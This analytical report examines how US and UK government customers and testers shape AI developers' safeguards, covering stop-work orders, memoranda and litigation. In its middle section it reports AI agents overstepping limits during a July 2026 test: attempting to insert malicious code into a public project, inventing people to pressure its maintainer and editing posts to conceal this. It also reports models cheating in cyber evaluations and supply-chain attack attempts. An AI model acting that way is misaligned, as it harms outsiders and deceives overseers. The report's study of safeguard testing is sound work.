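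Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave testers at both organizations several versions of the same system, from one with no safeguards to one with all of them switched on. Some were "helpful-only" models, which comply with requests that the public version would refuse.

Testers need the unprotected versions because a refusal does not show what a model can do. In a hypothetical test, the unprotected model completes 60 of 100 dangerous tasks and the public version completes 3, so the safeguards prevent 57. If the testers find a technique that raises the public version's score to 50, the safeguards offer little protection against anyone who knows it. If the unprotected model had completed only 4 tasks, the same technique would hardly matter, because the model could do so few of them even without safeguards.

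Anthropic also gave the testers its safeguard designs, a record of known weaknesses, and detailed rules on which requests it prohibits. The testers could see the scores that Anthropic's classifiers assigned to their attempts. A tester who sees the score fall from 95 to 70 knows that the last change helped, even if the filter still blocks the request. Seeing the scores therefore speeds up the search for weaknesses. An outsider would have none of this information, so the testers' success does not show how easily an outsider could do the same.

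Both companies say they changed their products as a result. Anthropic reported that it redesigned its safeguards in response to one general method of getting past them, because blocking only that method would have left similar ones open. OpenAI said it fixed security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, within one business day of the centre's report. These are the companies' own accounts, but a developer has little reason to invent a flaw in its own product.

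In late 2024, the centre and its British counterpart published joint reports on their pre-release tests of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The reports covered the models' abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and compared them with earlier models. Detailed descriptions of successful attacks are harder to publish because other people could copy them. The public therefore learns more about a model's abilities than about its safeguards, and usually relies on the developer to report what it fixed.

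### A safety partner that is also a customer

The Department of Energy, NNSA's parent department, both tests and buys Claude. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for NNSA, has one of the largest deployments of Claude for Enterprise in the department's laboratory system, according to Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise to empower scientists*. The lab's scientists use Claude for research on nuclear deterrence, energy and materials.

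Anthropic needs cleared staff and a way to run Claude on classified computers both to sell to the government and to test with it. It had already relied on its partnership with Amazon Web Services for NNSA's tests, which also gave it early experience with top secret systems. That experience is useful to a company that wants to sell to intelligence agencies. A developer with no government sales would have to pay for the staff and classified computing solely for safety work.

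Because of this overlap, a dispute over sales can also interrupt safety work. President Trump's directive of February 27, 2026, which a federal court later held unlawful, made no exception for work that protected the public from Anthropic's models.

### The stop-work orders

Within days, NNSA told its teams to "pause work" that it funded wherever they were using Anthropic's AI and sent the company "stop-work" orders, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic's technology (*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026).

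The public record does not identify the projects that stopped. NNSA's instruction was broad enough to cover both scientists' use of Claude in their research and the joint work on safeguards. Agencies send stop-work orders to contractors, so the orders to Anthropic suggest that the company was doing some work under contract. It is unclear whether that work included the classifier.

The classifier runs on Anthropic's own systems, so the orders could not have switched it off. If the orders covered the joint work, they would have stopped NNSA's experts from testing new models, revising the list of warning signs and checking later versions of the classifier. The effect would have grown over time, since a list based on tests of Claude 3 and 3.5 may not cover what people can do with a more capable model. Any pause in testing would have come at a bad time, because Anthropic announced its much stronger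 Mythos model on April 7, about five weeks after the directive.

The legal basis for the orders lasted about a month. On March 26, Judge Lin prohibited the agencies from enforcing anything they had done in response to the directive. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) took effect seven days later, on April 2. Kilpatrick Townsend's *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation* lists the Department of Energy among the agencies bound by the order. MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026) reports that the government then told the court that agencies had sent the injunction to their staff.

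Sending staff a court order does not show that work restarted. The GSA announced that it was withdrawing its ban and restoring Anthropic's models to its chat tool, but NNSA is not known to have made a similar announcement. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has given a date on which any paused project resumed. The injunction also left agencies free to take any lawful step they could have taken before the directive, so NNSA could still have ended a project for ordinary reasons such as cost.

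In August, Lin ruled that eight civilian agencies, including the Department of Energy, had unlawfully ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products. The agencies had argued that they were only choosing among optional AI models. Lin answered that they had cut ties because the president told them to, and that Anthropic had lost them as customers. The September appeals court ruling described in Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) concerned military contracts, so it does not by itself prevent NNSA from working with the company.

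The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, also acted on the directive, and several of its offices removed Anthropic's products in early March. Lin found too little evidence that this was a final decision and ruled for the department on that claim. Her account does not mention CAISI's testing. Officials could have continued it by arguing that examining a model for dangers is different from using it for government work. Trump's order to "cease all use" did not make that distinction, so an official who wanted to keep testing Claude had to decide whether it was safe to assume the order allowed it.

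## The United Kingdom as customer and safety tester

The United Kingdom's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) encouraged the rest of government to use frontier AI and also housed the AI Security Institute, which tests it for dangers. In 2025, DSIT signed agreements to bring models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind into public services. The institute, the British counterpart of the American testing centre CAISI, examines the same companies' models.

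Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up DSIT in July 2026, in his first week in office, but the overlap remained. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and the institute all moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments.

Most of the evidence comes from documents that the government, the institute and the companies chose to publish. Britain has no equivalent of the court record that Anthropic's lawsuit produced in the United States, so the public knows much less about what British officials asked for in private.

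### The three memoranda

The agreements are memoranda of understanding, which record what two parties hope to do together. The earliest is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). ITPro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services* reports that it was part of a plan in which ministers also renamed the AI Safety Institute. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July, and DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) in December. Each covers the use of the company's models and safety research on them.

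| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | Explore better online access to government information and services | Look for uses across government, possibly including justice, defence and education | Explore a "Gemini for Government" offer and seek to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum |
| Work with the institute | Continue joint research on capabilities and security risks | Possibly a new programme for sharing technical information, and joint work on safeguards | "Priority technical access" to frontier models, and joint research |
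| Feedback | Not mentioned | Possible partnerships with the public "to seek and implement feedback" | Not mentioned, but the curriculum model should meet the government's expectations for safety in education |
| Legal force | Voluntary and not binding | Voluntary and not binding | Voluntary and not binding, for 36 months |

Neither side could sue if the other did nothing. The OpenAI memorandum mentions feedback but does not specify who would give it or whether OpenAI would change a model in response. The curriculum version of Gemini is the clearest case of a British requirement that could shape a model, since the government would set the safety standard, but Google promised only to "seek to develop" this version.

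All three texts also state that they do not affect future purchasing. The Google memorandum adds that neither side intends to do anything that could create a conflict of interest in a later procurement. Such a conflict arises if Google's engineers help a ministry work out what a tool for teachers should do, because they learn the requirements before the company's competitors can bid. The clause does not address the other conflict, in which the government tests a company's models for dangers while encouraging officials to use them.

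Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggests that officials who come to depend on a company's tools will be more inclined to favour it in policy decisions. The government already depended on OpenAI to some extent when the company signed, because DSIT was using GPT-4o in Consult, a tool that sorts public responses to government consultations. But the government was also working with OpenAI's competitors, which makes it less dependent on any one company.

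### The GOV.UK assistant

DSIT chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website. The assistant runs on Claude, and Anthropic calls it one of the first major outcomes of the memorandum. It is meant to guide people through government processes and adapt its advice to each person, starting with employment. Users might ask it to help them find work or training, or to explain what support is available.

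Anthropic describes the assistant as an outcome of the memorandum, which was supposed to have no effect on purchasing. That is awkward, but it does not show that DSIT treated other suppliers unfairly. Anthropic probably had a head start, though, of the same kind that Google's engineers would have with the teachers' tool.

The requirements are public only in outline. In the memorandum, the government promised to give priority to responsiveness to public needs, privacy and trust, and Anthropic says it worked with DSIT on how to introduce AI safely. There are no known published trial results, and no known case in which users' experience led Anthropic to change Claude. Such feedback may exist in private, but the public documents cover the process only through the choice of supplier and the first use.

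Much of the useful feedback might never require a new model. If an outdated official page led the assistant to give a jobseeker last year's rule on working while claiming benefits, the government could correct the page.

The July reorganisation also divided responsibility for such a service. The Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK, moved to the culture department, while the Cabinet Office took over AI adoption across the civil service. This may separate the assistant's owner slightly from the institute, though the Cabinet Office still both promotes AI and houses the testers.

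### The institute's place in government

In October 2026, three months after Burnham announced the move, the AI Security Institute still described itself on its website as a directorate of DSIT. A directorate is part of a department and has no legal independence, so Burnham could move the institute without asking Parliament to change the law.

The AI Security Institute's leadership has overlapped with the government's. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited her with building up the institute and establishing AI Growth Zones, which are part of the government's economic programme. She then became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the new AI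 Taskforce, which is responsible for the government's overall AI strategy, including growth and the use of AI in public services.

This arrangement gives the testers a say in ministers' decisions, but a person responsible for safety findings also helps to advance a policy that those findings could count against. The institute's leaders sometimes disagree with the government in public. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The institute's directors can also address the prime minister openly, as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) did in November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

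The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government planned to give the institute an additional £120 million in its October 2026 budget. Because the institute is publicly funded, it does not have to sell its services to the companies it tests, though it depends on ministers. Ministers presented the increase as support for the economy, arguing that Britain would gain from AI only if its infrastructure and businesses could withstand the threats.

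### Access that others can withdraw

The institute receives models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, so a company can stop supplying them without breaking the law. The US government can also obstruct access. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. Politico's two sources were anonymous, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. In a letter that month, the institute confirmed that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it.

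On October 12, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said the government had been working with Washington and the developers to "retain access". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* says testing resumed after the Trump administration had blocked access, while The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. At a minimum, the institute had been unable to test Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it. Narayan admitted that a country relying on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

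Testers who could lose access have a reason to avoid offending a developer. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States, so the institute's lack of access is not evidence of punishment, even though it came soon after the institute published a damaging report about Anthropic's Mythos 5.

### The incident of July 2026

That report concerned a test that went wrong, in which the institute had asked AI agents to solve a hacking challenge inside a simulated network. It gave the agents internet access to download tools and, as is common in such tests, switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. On July 28, the institute's security team noticed data leaving one of the test machines through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

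The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), published a week later, disclosed that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of harm.

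| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in about 21 per cent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3 per cent. These rates do not reliably predict how the models would behave elsewhere. Some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so one bad run made others more likely. The institute was also unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

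The institute also criticised its own work. It had set up some tasks wrongly, which led the agents to believe they could succeed only by going beyond the simulated network. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, and it had no live monitoring of the test, although the behaviour had begun on July 25. The faulty tasks explain only part of the behaviour, because some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

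Both developers received the findings. OpenAI published its own account, which noted that the institute had not told the agents how they could use the internet. Anthropic said it planned to examine Mythos 5's transcripts. The institute followed up with a post on October 1 about its security changes and another on October 23 about the causes of Mythos 5's behaviour.

### Other unfavourable findings

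A week before the incident, the AI Security Institute had reported that it found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. On September 28 it reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. Such attacks put malicious code into software that other people rely on.

OpenAI had given a more favourable picture on September 3, when it began releasing the model. Its system card described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI had run Astra on 54,218 simulated coding tasks from its own staff and recorded 34 serious warnings, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both accounts can be true, because a model can behave better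 in everyday programming and worse when it has a hacking task and a tempting target. A buyer who read only OpenAI's summary could easily have missed that difference.

These reports are good evidence that the institute does not simply protect the government's suppliers. It named Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the main offender even though DSIT had chosen Anthropic for GOV.UK and Burnham had, less than two weeks earlier, put the institute under the department leading AI adoption.

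The July incident would have been hard to keep quiet, however, because the agents had approached strangers and the institute needed GitHub's help to remove what they had left behind. The cheating report is stronger evidence that the institute is willing to publish, because no outsider had seen the cheating. The Astra finding is weaker evidence, because Socket was discussing the institute's result in early September, before the institute published its post.

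### Findings that may remain unpublished

It is not publicly clear who approves the institute's reports. The three memoranda neither let the companies veto its findings nor guarantee its right to publish them. A separate research agreement with Google DeepMind provides for joint publications, according to the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, and Google's researchers would presumably have a say in those. Ministers may be able to delay or stop a report, since the institute is part of a department, but no case of this is publicly known.

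The institute says it shares "many" of its findings, but outsiders cannot tell how many unfavourable ones it leaves unpublished. A full list of its tests would at least show which had no published result, but Narayan did not name every model the institute was testing in October. The institute can also have good reasons to withhold a finding, such as the risk that others would copy an attack or the need to protect developers' confidential information.

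The published findings were also more unwelcome to the developers than to the government. Reports of dangerous models support the case for a well-funded institute, and ministers increased its budget after a summer of such incidents. A harder test would be publishing a finding that a service the government had already launched was unsafe, for example that the GOV.UK assistant gave jobseekers harmful advice. None of the posts on the institute's list up to late October is about the assistant. That may only be because the institute concentrates on severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and checking advice about benefits may be another team's job.

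## Whether safety judgements stay independent of government customers

Nobody can test whether a developer would have made the same safety judgements if the Pentagon had wanted the opposite in their negotiations. Any answer has to come from comparing the seven cases and from the reasons that developers and officials gave at the time.

| Case | Who asked for what | Channel | Layer changed | Direction | What is public |
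|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Security agencies wanted fewer refusals of classified material | User reports and agency tests | Model, usage policy and runtime safeguard | Loosened | Anthropic's announcement and sworn statements, but no test results |
| "Any lawful use" | The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions | Contract talks, then exclusion | Usage policy, with two restrictions kept | Partly loosened | Emails, sworn statements and two rulings |
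| OpenAI, Google and xAI | The Pentagon wanted all lawful uses and, in an OpenAI draft, few refusals | Prototype agreements and contracts | Contract terms, and at Google adjustable filters | Loosened, though OpenAI later tightened a clause | Excerpts, redacted documents and press reports |
| Political neutrality | The president wanted accurate and neutral answers | Purchasing rules | Contract terms, with no model change traced to them | Neither | The rules and two developers' bias tests, but no complaints |
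| General Services Administration (GSA) clause | GSA wanted control of its data and, at first, no refusals based on vendor policy | Standard contract terms | None yet from the drafts | Tightened on data, loosened on refusals in March only | Both drafts and the comments |
| Nuclear safeguards | Government experts wanted to detect dangerous requests | Joint development and tests | Runtime safeguards | Tightened | Anthropic's account, with the main findings secret |
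| United Kingdom | Ministers wanted better services, and testers wanted safer models | Voluntary agreements and test reports | Safeguards, after joint testing | Tightened | The agreements and many test reports, but no trial results for the GOV.UK assistant |

Governments mostly asked for fewer limits on their own staff and more limits on everyone else. This pattern is not enough to establish their motive. The requests make sense if vetted staff are less likely to misuse a model, but an agency that only wanted more power for itself would make the same requests.

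Anthropic changed Claude or the software around it when officials gave the company information it lacked, such as a list of warning signs or reports of needless refusals. When officials used contract terms or threats, the known changes were to contracts and usage policies. There is no public evidence that a developer retrained a model because of an agency's threat. This is only mildly reassuring, because the models most likely to show such a change run on classified networks.

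### The developer's finding on reliability

Anthropic did not change its finding that Claude is not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, even though the Pentagon wanted permission for that use and was ready to punish a refusal. FIRE et al.'s *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026) quotes a sworn statement by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, that today's AI systems "are not capable of reliably carrying out lethal autonomous warfare".

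This rules out the simplest failure, in which a developer's findings follow the customer's wishes, but it does not show that test results determined the finding. Anthropic had never tested Claude for autonomous warfare, so Kaplan was reasoning from how the model behaves in other uses. He may well be right, but if Anthropic had measured how often Claude mistook a school bus for a troop carrier, the Pentagon could have compared that rate with a human crew's, and both sides would have known what result would change the finding.

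OpenAI, Google and xAI have published no comparable finding about their own models. They may have tested the models and been satisfied with their reliability, or they may have left that judgement to the Pentagon. If they left it to the Pentagon, they made no judgement of their own whose independence anyone could examine.

### The choice of permitted uses

The customer influenced which uses Anthropic permits. Anthropic says in its rehearing request that it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Yet Kaplan had described the ordinary usage policy, which bans weapons design among other things, as the company's judgement of how to balance benefits against harms.

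A seller can reasonably treat buyers differently. A locksmith may sell lock picks to the police but not to a stranger, because the stranger is more likely to be a burglar. This judgement depends on who the customer is, not on what the customer wants. Anthropic may have reasoned the same way about weapons design, or it may have given up restrictions it still thought sensible in order to keep the two it cared about most. The outcome looks the same either way, and the company has not published its reasons for each concession.

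OpenAI's surveillance clause became stricter after the public and the company's own staff objected to the first version. The Pentagon had already accepted that version, and OpenAI asked for the change. OpenAI therefore did not simply follow its customer, but it was responding to criticism rather than to the results of model tests. A company that changes its limits under public pressure may also change them under pressure from a military customer.

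### The state's own testing

Linda DeAngelo's *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981) defines the quality of an audit as the chance that the auditor both discovers a breach in the client's accounts and reports it. The same definition is useful for describing how a tester of AI models can fail, because a tester needs skill and access to find a fault and independence to report it. If a tester discovers 80 per cent of a model's serious faults and reports 90 per cent of those, the public learns of 72 per cent.

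A dispute with a supplier can reduce the share of faults the public learns about, even if testers remain just as honest. If officials lose half their testing time and so find only 40 per cent of the faults, but still report nine in ten of those, the public learns of 36 per cent. The stop-work orders that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) sent Anthropic could have had this effect if they covered red-teaming. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute was similarly unable to test Mythos 5.1 at its release.

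The British institute has the best public record on reporting among the government testers in these cases. It identified a model from one of the government's own suppliers as mainly responsible for a serious incident. The findings of NNSA's testers are secret, so outsiders can't know whether those testers have done the same.

The Pentagon's assessment of Anthropic was also a safety judgement, and it does badly on this measure. Emil Michael, the official who wrote it, counted the company's growing hostility in the press as a reason for a higher risk level. An executive's comments to a newspaper are little evidence of whether a model will work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the evidence for the Pentagon's actions "slim". The D.C. Circuit upheld one designation on other grounds, but that does not make the complaint about the press more relevant to safety.

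### Telling adaptation from pressure

Most customers who ask for changes are helping a company improve its product. In *Lead Users* (1986), the economist Eric von Hippel described customers who need something months or years before the rest of the market and would benefit greatly from a solution. Manufacturers can learn from them what everyone else will want later.

Security agencies partly fit this description, because they needed a capable model on a closed network that could work through long confidential documents, and banks and hospitals may want much the same. A developer that changes its mind after working with such a customer has learned something. The description fits less well when agencies want a model for offensive cyber operations, which few other customers could lawfully carry out.

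Unlike von Hippel's lead users, some government customers can designate a manufacturer a national security risk. When an agency with this power asks for fewer refusals and the developer agrees, outsiders would need evidence from inside the company to tell whether the developer was persuaded or afraid.

Dates in a developer's files would help most in telling whether a safety judgement was independent of a government customer. If the files showed that engineers tested a model's summaries of threat reports in March and the company removed a refusal in April because the summaries were accurate, the change would look like adaptation. If a sales manager promised the change in March and the engineers ran the tests afterwards, the tests probably had little to do with the decision.

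Comparing similar customers would also help show whether safety judgements are independent. Anthropic adjusted its commercial model for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention after the model refused some of the agency's prompts. A university laboratory that studies the same diseases and vets its staff as carefully poses about the same risk. If the laboratory reported the same refusals and got the same help, the agency's power probably did not affect Anthropic's decision. If Anthropic turned the laboratory away, the company would have to explain what distinguished the two customers.

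A developer's record of refused requests also helps show whether its safety judgements are independent. A developer that weighs each request on the evidence should refuse some from every customer and restore a limit when later tests go badly. If limits for government customers only ever loosened, whatever the test results, pressure from those customers would be the better explanation.

By these standards, the fix for the public health agency looks like adaptation, because scientists had reported a real obstacle and nobody was threatening Anthropic over it. The "minimal refusal rates" that the Pentagon sought from OpenAI would be harder to defend, because that target covers justified refusals as well as mistaken ones. OpenAI says it rejected the wording. That would be some evidence of independence if it could be checked, but the final contract is not public.

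### The size of the Pentagon's leverage

The Pentagon's purchases were small for Anthropic. The 2025 agreement had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, an average of $100 million a year. At the end of 2025 the company's run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year, was about $9 billion:

$100 million / $9 billion ≈ 1.1%

Reuters reported, citing one source, that the run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. The same $100 million is about 0.15 per cent of that. Even these shares are probably too high, because the department at first committed only about 1 per cent of the ceiling on OpenAI's equivalent award.

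Exclusion threatened far more than the loss of this agreement. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* quotes the company's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, on the total. AllMind AI's *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions*, a second-hand summary, gives examples of individual deals. Reading "hundreds of millions" as at least $200 million and "multiple billions" as at least $2 billion gives these minimum shares:

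| What Anthropic stood to lose | Amount | Share of a $9 billion run rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreement, yearly average of the ceiling | $100 million | 1.1% |
| Two financial firms' deals, held up over cancellation rights | $80 million | 0.9% |
| Fall in expected yearly public-sector revenue | $150 million | 1.7% |
| 2026 revenue tied to Pentagon work | "hundreds of millions" | at least 2.2% |
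| 2026 revenue across the whole business | "multiple billions" | at least 22% |

Unlike an ordinary customer, a government that leaves could cost a company more than its own spending, because other customers may wonder whether they should leave too. Two financial firms refused to complete deals worth a combined $80 million unless they could cancel them unilaterally, and another customer cut a $10 million deal in half. The $80 million is nearly as much as the Pentagon could have spent with Anthropic in an average year.

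Anthropic's estimates may be high and are hard to check against what happened. Its revenue grew about sevenfold in seven months, but a court had suspended the broadest measures from early April, and a loss of several billion dollars could go unnoticed amid such fast growth.

Uncertainty about what the government might do next added to the pressure. When Anthropic's lawyer asked for a promise of no further retaliation before the next hearing, a Justice Department lawyer replied that he was "not prepared to offer any commitments on that issue", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. A customer considering a three-year contract with Anthropic had to allow for the possibility that an executive order might follow.

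The state's power over a large developer therefore comes mainly from its authority over other companies and very little from its own spending. The two rulings reduced that power but did not remove it, because contractors must still keep Anthropic's products out of their Pentagon work. The National Law Review advises them to check for indirect uses too and to be careful about what they certify, which may lead some to drop Claude altogether because that is simpler. The remaining risk is probably closer to the hundreds of millions in the table than to the billions.

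A small developer would depend more on a large government contract than a big one would. For a company that takes in $200 million a year, an agreement worth $100 million a year would be half its revenue, and the Pentagon could influence the company just by hinting that it might not renew.

### Capture by a large customer

Capture means that a company comes to judge its decisions from a customer's point of view, which can happen without any threat. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore et al., 2006) argues that most biased auditors sincerely believe they are being objective and are not corrupt. They come to share the client's view gradually, through many small decisions that each seem reasonable.

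Something similar could happen to engineers who work beside military staff. They hear every day about analysts whose urgent summaries the model refused to write, but never meet anyone put on a watch list because of a wrongful summary. After a year, they may sincerely believe that most refusals are mistakes. OpenAI's agreement creates this risk by allowing its engineers to work in combatant commands. Their presence also gives the company its best chance of noticing misuse, so keeping them away would make misuse harder to detect.

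Government revenue is too small to sway a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars as a whole, but it can more easily sway the team that serves the government, whose jobs and bonuses may depend on those contracts. A developer could reduce this risk by having people outside that team decide which of the model's refusals to remove.

Employees also press companies to resist government demands. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* reports that the organisers of one letter urged Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject the Pentagon's demands and tell workers about their contracts with immigration agencies. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, so they have influence. But Google signed its classified agreement despite hundreds of objections, which suggests that this influence is limited.

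### An elected government and a private veto

Supporters of the Pentagon argue that independence from an elected government is not obviously a virtue. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to one that becomes embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Sam Altman of OpenAI made a related point, apparently aimed at Anthropic, when he called it "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power (Fortune, 2026).

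Thayer's distinction is a good one, because a supplier that declines at the start leaves the military with one fewer option, whereas one that objects after two years of integration can disrupt work that people depend on. But Anthropic's two restrictions were in the terms from the beginning, and it was the Pentagon that asked to change them.

The democratic argument also depends on who represents the voters. Congress decides what is lawful, but the "any lawful use" clause came from the defence secretary. If Congress had debated AI surveillance and permitted it, a company that refused to help would be opposing a democratic decision. It could still refuse, as a pacifist printer may refuse to print recruiting posters, but it could not complain that Congress had failed to consider the matter.

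Congress has left most questions about surveillance undecided. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) and its accompanying brief describe the gaps. Federal statutes do not stop agencies from buying data about Americans that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain. Intelligence agencies read the constitutional protections for such data narrowly, and enforcement of the existing rules is weak. Both civil liberties groups campaign against surveillance, but their point about purchased data fits OpenAI's experience. OpenAI had to amend its contract to cover data bought from brokers, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

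A company's veto over how the government uses AI is most dangerous when that company is the only supplier, as one was on the military's most sensitive networks until early 2026. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight other companies, so no company could block a use alone.

Competition weakens developers' independence because a company that objects to a use loses the business without preventing the use. A supplier can veto a government's use of a model only if the government cannot replace that supplier, whereas captured suppliers are usually replaceable, so a government can hardly face both problems at once. Since May, the Pentagon has had more reason to worry about suppliers that won't tell it when a model is unfit for a task.

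### The friend-of-the-court briefs and safety speech

Outsiders can submit their views to an American court in a friend-of-the-court brief. The D.C. Circuit's docket lists 15 such briefs for Anthropic at the main stage of the case and one for the government, from Thayer. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, former service secretaries and several technology trade associations. Across the two cases, Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2026) and Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) also took its side. Courts do not decide cases by the number of briefs on each side, and Anthropic lost the D.C. Circuit case despite its wide range of supporters.

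The brief by FIRE et al., an alliance of free speech, digital rights and libertarian groups, makes two arguments. The narrower is that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for what it said in public, and that other companies will now keep quiet. Hegseth had promised to move to a "more patriotic" service, a comment about opinions rather than engineering. The groups argue that any company dealing with this administration could reasonably expect punishment if it refuses an official's request.

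This matters for safety because developers know more about their models' faults than anyone else. In DeAngelo's terms, they are good at discovering faults, but fear of the customer makes them less likely to report them. A developer that found its model unreliable at choosing targets might still tell the Pentagon in private. But Congress, other buyers and the public would not find out, and officials who wanted to deploy the model anyway would face no outside questions.

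The groups also argue more broadly that Claude's safeguards are speech. Anthropic's staff chose the values they trained into the model, so on this view the government cannot remove its safeguards, just as it cannot tell a newspaper what to print. This argument is too broad, because if a safeguard is speech, a law requiring one may also compel speech. A careless developer could use the same argument to resist a rule against helping people make nerve agents. The groups themselves quote a legal scholar who suggests that requiring companies to train models on constitutional principles might be compelled speech.

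The comparison with newspapers also leaves out that the Pentagon was a buyer. A department that orders a different product is not censoring the original, and the groups concede that it generally has leeway in choosing contractors. Their case is much stronger where the government went beyond choosing a supplier and tried to damage the company's other business.

Evidence that the dispute silenced anyone is mixed. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic* that more than 30 employees of the two companies filed a brief for Anthropic within hours of its lawsuit, warning of harm to American competitiveness. They included Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist. But Irpan (2026) stresses in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* that every signatory acted in a personal capacity. Microsoft (2026) filed in its own name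 to support a temporary halt to the designation.

Neither OpenAI nor Google filed its own brief in the D.C. Circuit, although the definition of manipulation at issue there also covers their models. They may have feared the Pentagon's reaction, but they were also competing for the work Anthropic had lost, which alone could explain their silence. A clearer sign of fear would be a developer that stopped publishing its models' limits in military work, but developers had published very little on the subject in the first place.

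### The revised scaling policy

On February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, the company's revised Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. The policy is Anthropic's own set of rules on the precautions that more capable models require. According to Semafor, the old version committed the company to stop training a model that crossed a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. The revised version replaced that promise with more flexible responses.

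The date suggested that the two events might be connected. Engadget wrote in *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* that together they "arguably paint a chilling picture". A CNN report carried by CP24 (2026) also placed the pledge change in the context of growing pressure from the government and rivals.

Anthropic gave other reasons. In the announcement quoted by Fortune (2026), it said the policy environment had shifted towards "prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth", while federal discussion of safety had made little progress. Amodei had mentioned "commercial pressure" in an interview. Kaplan told Time that the change was motivated more by concern for safety than by competition. However, Semafor reports that an executive also told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". That argument is about competition, but it can also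 be about safety if the company believes that a careless rival would take its place.

A coincidence of dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the dispute produced so many notable dates. Hegseth issued his AI strategy on January 9. Amodei discussed his limits with the New York Times on February 12, Axios reported the Pentagon's threats on February 16, the meeting took place on February 24, and Amodei refused publicly on February 26. Of the 59 days in January and February, 21 fall within two days of one of these events, so a policy released on a random day in those months would have had about a 36 per cent chance of looking connected to the dispute.

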